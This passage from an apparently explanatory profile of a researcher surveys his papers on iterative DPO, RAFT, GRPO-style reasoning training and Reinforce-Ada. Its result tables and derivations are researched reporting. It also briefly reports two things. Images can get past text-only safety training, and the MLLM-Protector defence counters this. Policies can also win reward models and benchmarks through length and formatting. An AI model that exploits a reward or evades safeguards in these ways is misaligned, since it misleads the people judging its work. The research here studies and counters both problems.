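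Rejection sampling does work for text. It draws a response from the initial policy and accepts it with probability $e^{(r-R)/\eta}$, where $R$ is the highest possible reward. In the example with $\eta = 1$, it always accepts the better answer and accepts the worse one 37% of the time, which gives the correct split of 73 to 27.

If typical responses are 1 point below the best and $\eta = 0.1$, the sampler accepts only about one in 22,000 and wastes the rest. Xiong and colleagues reduce this waste by lowering $\eta$ in stages. Each stage starts from a policy close to the previous stage's target, so its own target is never far away. With 11 stages, the acceptance rate in each rises to about 40%. The recursive diffusion sampler Dong worked on in the same period also breaks a hard sampling problem into short steps.

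### What new comparisons add

The theoretical part of the paper analyzes how many human comparisons it takes to find a good policy. If all the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, the error bound depends on how well the data cover the responses the best policy would produce. This is a serious limitation because training can move a policy far from the initial model, toward responses that are rare in the reward model's training data.

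The main theorem is about collecting new comparisons in rounds. In each round, one policy is the best guess so far. A second policy, called the "enhancer", is chosen to differ from it where the reward estimates are most uncertain, provided that the information is worth the KL divergence between the two. People then compare a response from each. If the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features, then with high probability one of the best guesses comes within about $\epsilon$ of the highest possible $J$, after at most

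$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\epsilon^2}\right)\quad\text{comparisons, where}\quad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}}$$

Here $B$ is a limit on the size of the reward function's weights, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The guarantee does not require an existing dataset with good coverage.

Nobody has an exact formula for the uncertainty of a large neural network, and the theorem also assumes that the algorithm can compute each Gibbs policy exactly. For their main experiment, Xiong and colleagues used the initial model as the second policy. Their theory also applies to this version, but only if the starting data have good coverage.

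That experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, in place of human raters. Ordinary DPO trained on 77,000 fixed comparisons. Iterative DPO used the same number, but 52,000 of them compared responses collected during three rounds of training. Iterative DPO reached a mean reward of 2.67, against 2.15 for ordinary DPO. UltraRM had provided both the training labels and these rewards, so a separate evaluation by GPT-4 is a useful check. On 100 prompts, iterative DPO won 42 comparisons against ordinary DPO, lost 13 and tied 45.

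Staged rejection sampling, which trained on the model's own responses without any new comparisons from UltraRM, reached 2.59. It achieved more than four fifths of the improvement over ordinary DPO. The paper still favors new feedback because a reward model trained on fixed data becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from those data.

They also tried iterative DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, using the best of eight responses for exploration. By the second round, it outperformed both ordinary DPO and RAFT on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark. After three rounds, it won 24.17% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4 after correction for length and 30.49% without it, so some of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. A stronger reward model and better prompts later raised the length-corrected figure to 34.79%.

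### Side effects of alignment

Dong also contributed to two papers on how to align a model without damaging its other abilities. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that RAFT-style training made a 3-billion-parameter model worse at translation and reading comprehension as its reward increased. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives they tried. Using different proportions for different layers improved it further, though some loss remained.

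*MLLM-Protector* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense for models that accept images, since images can get around safety training that covers only text. The method leaves the main model unchanged and adds one model to detect harmful responses and another to rewrite them. It cut the success rate of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA from 38% to 8%. LLaVA's score on a standard image question benchmark fell from 62.0 to 60.8, compared with 49.2 after ordinary safety fine-tuning.

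## What did he do at Salesforce, and what has he done since?

Dong's best-known project at Salesforce was *RLHF Workflow*, which turned the previous year's iterative DPO into a recipe that other groups could reproduce. From late 2024 he worked increasingly on mathematical reasoning, where a computer can check the answers. He has continued this work at Microsoft.

### Fixed and fresh preference data

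In early 2024, most open-source alignment projects ran DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. DPO does without a separate reward model by turning the formula for the best policy around. If the best policy multiplies each old probability by $e^{r/\eta}$ and divides by $Z$, then the reward must be

$$r(a) = \eta \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \eta \ln Z$$

The unknown $Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference between two rewards. The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. DPO therefore trains the policy to minimise

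$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\eta \ln\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_0(a^+)} - \eta \ln\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_0(a^-)}\right)$$

where $a^+$ is the preferred response, $a^-$ is the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the shirt example with $\eta = 1$, the sensible advice doubled from 20% to 40% and the useless advice fell from 80% to 60%. The expression in brackets is then $\ln 2 - \ln 0.75$, or about 0.98, which is the reward difference of 1 apart from rounding.

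This is "offline" learning because the comparisons, often between responses that other models wrote, exist before training starts. To show how far training can move a policy away from such data, Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 work, in which the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion.

Anthropic and Meta had dealt with the problem by collecting new comparisons as Claude and Llama 2 changed, which makes the learning "online". But they used PPO and did not publish all their data and training details. *RLHF Workflow* was an attempt to give everyone else an online method.

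### A reward model instead of raters

Paying people to compare responses in every round was not feasible for an open project, so the group used a reward model instead. They trained it on ten public datasets with about 850,000 comparisons. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, rather than people, had labelled roughly two thirds of those comparisons.

On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better response, it scored 87.8% for safety and 86.4% for reasoning. UltraRM-13B, the model that had stood in for human raters in the 2023 experiments, scored 55.0% and 62.4%. Dong and colleagues credit the improvement mostly to extra data on safety, mathematics and code, and to a stronger base model.

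They also trained a model that compares two responses directly. It did better on reasoning, at 94.7%, but it can take 28 comparisons to rank eight responses, whereas the reward model needs only eight scores. Scores also make it easier to subtract a penalty for length.

### The loop

The starting policy was LLaMA-3-8B, which the group fine-tuned on public examples of good answers. Each round then had three steps:

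1. The current policy writes several responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Half use a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half use 0.7, which gives more predictable text. (The paper gives the number of responses as 8 in one place and 16 in another.)
2. The reward model ranks the responses, and the best and the worst become a preference pair.
3. DPO trains the policy on the accumulated pairs, with the KL penalty measured from the starting policy.

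The group ran three rounds, using 60,000 prompts in all. Each round started from the previous round's policy instead of the initial one, which halved the training time without hurting the results.

In the 2023 theory, a second policy called the "enhancer" explores where the reward estimates are most uncertain. Pairing the best response with the worst is a practical substitute for it. Picking the best of eight responses produces a noticeably different policy, but its KL divergence from the current one is at most $\ln 8 - 7/8$, or about 1.2. A large gap in scores is only a rough sign of uncertainty, though, since two responses can have very different scores even when the reward estimates are quite certain.

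### Results and their limits

The main results are for two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates corrected for response length. Arena-Hard uses 500 demanding requests from real users, and its results were not corrected for length.

| Model (all 8 billion parameters) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
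|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 78.8 |
| Iterative DPO with UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 |
| Meta's own LLaMA-3-8B chatbot | 22.9 | 20.6 | 79.6 |

These were strong results for a small open model in May 2024. The model beat Meta's chatbot of the same size on all three tests, and on AlpacaEval 2 it scored slightly higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which got 30.2.

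The table is weaker evidence that online learning beats offline learning, because the offline model trained on a different dataset, Nectar, with different prompts and a different judge of the responses. The 2023 experiment was a fairer test because it gave both methods the same number of comparisons. The table also shows that the online loop did slightly worse than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 when UltraRM-13B was the reward model, so fresh data were not much use without a good reward model.

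Another problem was that the model gave long answers, averaging 656 units on Arena-Hard without a length penalty. Subtracting 0.001 per character from the reward cut the average to 382 and raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 38.1, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1 to 22.1. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers. If so, part of the main model's lead there came from verbosity. They also noticed that online training produced more bullet points and bold text, and considered this an important reason for the higher win rates.

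They warned that small models can overfit benchmarks and that a model with a high score may still have limited ability. Another version of their model scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but its academic scores dropped significantly. They chose the version to present by having people read its answers to randomly chosen prompts. Changing the GPT judge's configuration raised that version's AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.3 to 37.2, a larger increase than many published improvements.

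The group released the models, the curated datasets and step-by-step code, and added a new fine-tuning dataset and model in November 2024. The release was probably more useful to other researchers than the scores, because they could swap in a different reward model or prompt set and see what changed.

### From preferences to checkable answers

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. This replaces the weakest part of this recipe, the learned reward model, which can wrongly give higher scores to responses with emoji or extra paragraphs.

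The change of direction is visible in Dong's list of papers on csauthors.net, a directory of computer science authors. Many of those from late 2024 and early 2025 are about multi-step reasoning, long chains of thought and faster ways to generate them. One of these, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-step Reasoning*, argues that DPO is poorly suited to multi-step reasoning because reasoning data rarely come in preference pairs, and because DPO treats all the tokens in a response alike, which makes it bad at identifying which step went wrong.

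In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Many open projects adopted GRPO as a result. It draws several responses to a prompt and gives response $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive weight makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If one of four responses is correct, it gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. GRPO needs no critic model, unlike PPO.

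In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked whether GRPO was better than simpler methods. Dong and Wei Xiong contributed equally to the paper. The team returned to RAFT, which in this setting keeps all the correct responses to a prompt and trains on them. They also tested Reinforce, a much older algorithm that here uses a raw reward of 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. They trained the models on problems from a collection of about 860,000, with four responses per prompt, and scored each method by its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

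| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not reported |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain RAFT, then two years old, did about as well as PPO on the Qwen model and better than iterative DPO, the method used in *RLHF Workflow*. The top three methods' scores on that model are too close to rank.

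RAFT++ fixes a small flaw in RAFT. The policy generates a large batch of responses and then goes through several updates on them, so after the first update it is training on text from a slightly older version of itself. RAFT++ weights each token by its current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it. It also clips this ratio, usually at 1.2 on the upper side, so a token that started at 10% stops contributing to the update once its probability passes about 12%. With the weights but no clipping, the method did worse than plain RAFT.

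### Why learning from correct answers stalls

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed down after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, which fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO for both models. Training only on correct responses reinforces solutions that the policy already produces. Performance improves quickly, but the policy soon writes nearly the same solution every time and rarely produces a new one. Penalising wrong answers seems to slow this narrowing by shifting probability away from responses the policy has just produced.

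A further experiment supports the explanation. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise more. On the LLaMA model, this kept the entropy steadier, and RAFT++ did better late in training.

However, wrong answers are not always useful. If all four responses to a prompt are wrong, Reinforce makes all four less likely, but nothing in the data indicates what should become more likely instead. In GRPO, each reward then equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the prompt has no effect. Xiong and colleagues concluded that most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes from dropping these prompts.

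They tested this on the LLaMA model by adding one change at a time to Reinforce. Removing the prompts with only wrong responses gave the largest improvement, while removing those with only correct responses did little alone. Removing both, a version called Reinforce-Rej, kept the entropy healthier and gave a slightly better reward. Reinforce-Rej matched GRPO's accuracy while staying closer to the starting policy. Also dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing.

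Subtracting the mean reward also gives every response zero weight when all are wrong, so it should have helped Reinforce for the same reason. But it did not improve the reward, and it moved the policy further from its starting point. The ablation is good evidence that dividing by the standard deviation matters little and that prompts with no correct response hurt Reinforce, but it does not fully explain why GRPO works.

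### Trying harder on hard problems

The drawback of dropping a prompt is that the model never learns to solve it. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, four attempts all fail 66% of the time. With 16 attempts that falls to 19%, and with 32 to 3%. The model could solve many of the prompts that seem hopeless if it had more attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, solved 26.5% of a set of problems on the first try but 81.3% at least once in 256 tries.

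Drawing 256 responses to every prompt would take far too much computation. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao et al., 2025), which Dong co-wrote, had already described a method that gives different prompts different numbers of responses. The method estimates each prompt's difficulty from a small first sample, but a hard prompt will often show no successes in that sample, which makes it look impossible.

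*Reinforce-Ada*, first posted in October 2025 with Dong's Microsoft Research affiliation, addresses this problem. Its main version keeps sampling responses to a prompt until it has enough correct and enough incorrect ones, or reaches a limit of 32. Getting one correct response takes $1/p$ attempts on average when the success rate is $p$, so hard prompts automatically receive more attempts. The algorithm then picks four responses for training, two correct and two incorrect where possible, but uses all the attempts to estimate $p$.

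A later version of the paper adds a theoretical reason for doing this. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of $p$ over all prompts. Xiong and colleagues suggest maximising the average of $\ln p$ instead, so that raising $p$ from 10% to 20% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. The gradient of $\ln p$ contains a factor of $1/p$, which gives hard prompts more weight. Choosing four responses per prompt removes this extra weight, so the algorithm restores it by multiplying the gradient by $1/p$.

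On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the adaptive method averaged 47.6% accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems. GRPO reached 45.3% with four responses per prompt and 47.3% with sixteen. DAPO, which discards uninformative prompts and draws new ones, reached 45.9%. The adaptive method matched sixteen-response GRPO while drawing roughly eight to ten responses per prompt and training on only four. On three other models, it beat four-response GRPO by 1.1 to 1.3 points. Those smaller gains are harder to interpret because the adaptive method drew more responses and there was no larger GRPO run to compare it with.

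Because of the extra sampling, each training step took 2.8 times as long as with four-response GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times as long on a 7-billion-parameter one. Xiong and colleagues expect a better implementation to be faster, since every step in the current one has to wait for the slowest response.

The amount of sampling needed was high at first because correct answers were rare, then fell, and rose again after about 300 steps because wrong answers had become rare. A simpler version that stopped after collecting enough correct responses needed less sampling as the model improved, but its final accuracy was lower on all four models. This agrees with the earlier finding that a policy needs some wrong answers to keep learning.

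The experiments do not test the method on the hardest problems, because before training the group removed every problem that the base model failed in all 16 attempts. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time would have a 72% chance of being removed. The method can recover some of the information that small samples miss, but it is less clear how well it would work on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

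### Work published in 2026

Dong is the third author of *Beyond 'Aha!'* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, a publication of the main conference on computational linguistics. The group first posted the paper in May 2025, while he was at Salesforce.

The title refers to the moments when a reasoning model stops, identifies a mistake and tries another approach. Reinforcement learning can bring out this behaviour, but nobody can predict when it will appear or how reliably. Hu and colleagues therefore train three skills directly: deduction (working out what follows from given rules), induction (finding a rule from examples) and abduction (finding a likely explanation for an observation). A program generates the exercises and checks the answers. They train a separate model on each skill, merge the models' weights, and then apply reinforcement learning in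 a particular field such as mathematics.

They report an improvement of more than 10% over ordinary instruction-tuned models. Starting the final stage from the merged model also raised the best performance that the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models could reach. The approach is nearly the opposite of *Reinforce-Ada*, which changes how much the model trains on each problem but doesn't specify how it should reason.

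Dong's Hugging Face profile indicates that he was still working on mathematical reasoning in spring 2026. He had recently updated an evaluation dataset for *Reinforce-Ada* and a dataset with "livemath" in its name.

### Public statements on safety and policy

Dong does not discuss AI risk or governance on his homepage or his Microsoft profile. He writes on the homepage that his recent work is about the "reproducibility and interpretability" of large models, but he presents this as a research interest and does not connect it to safety.
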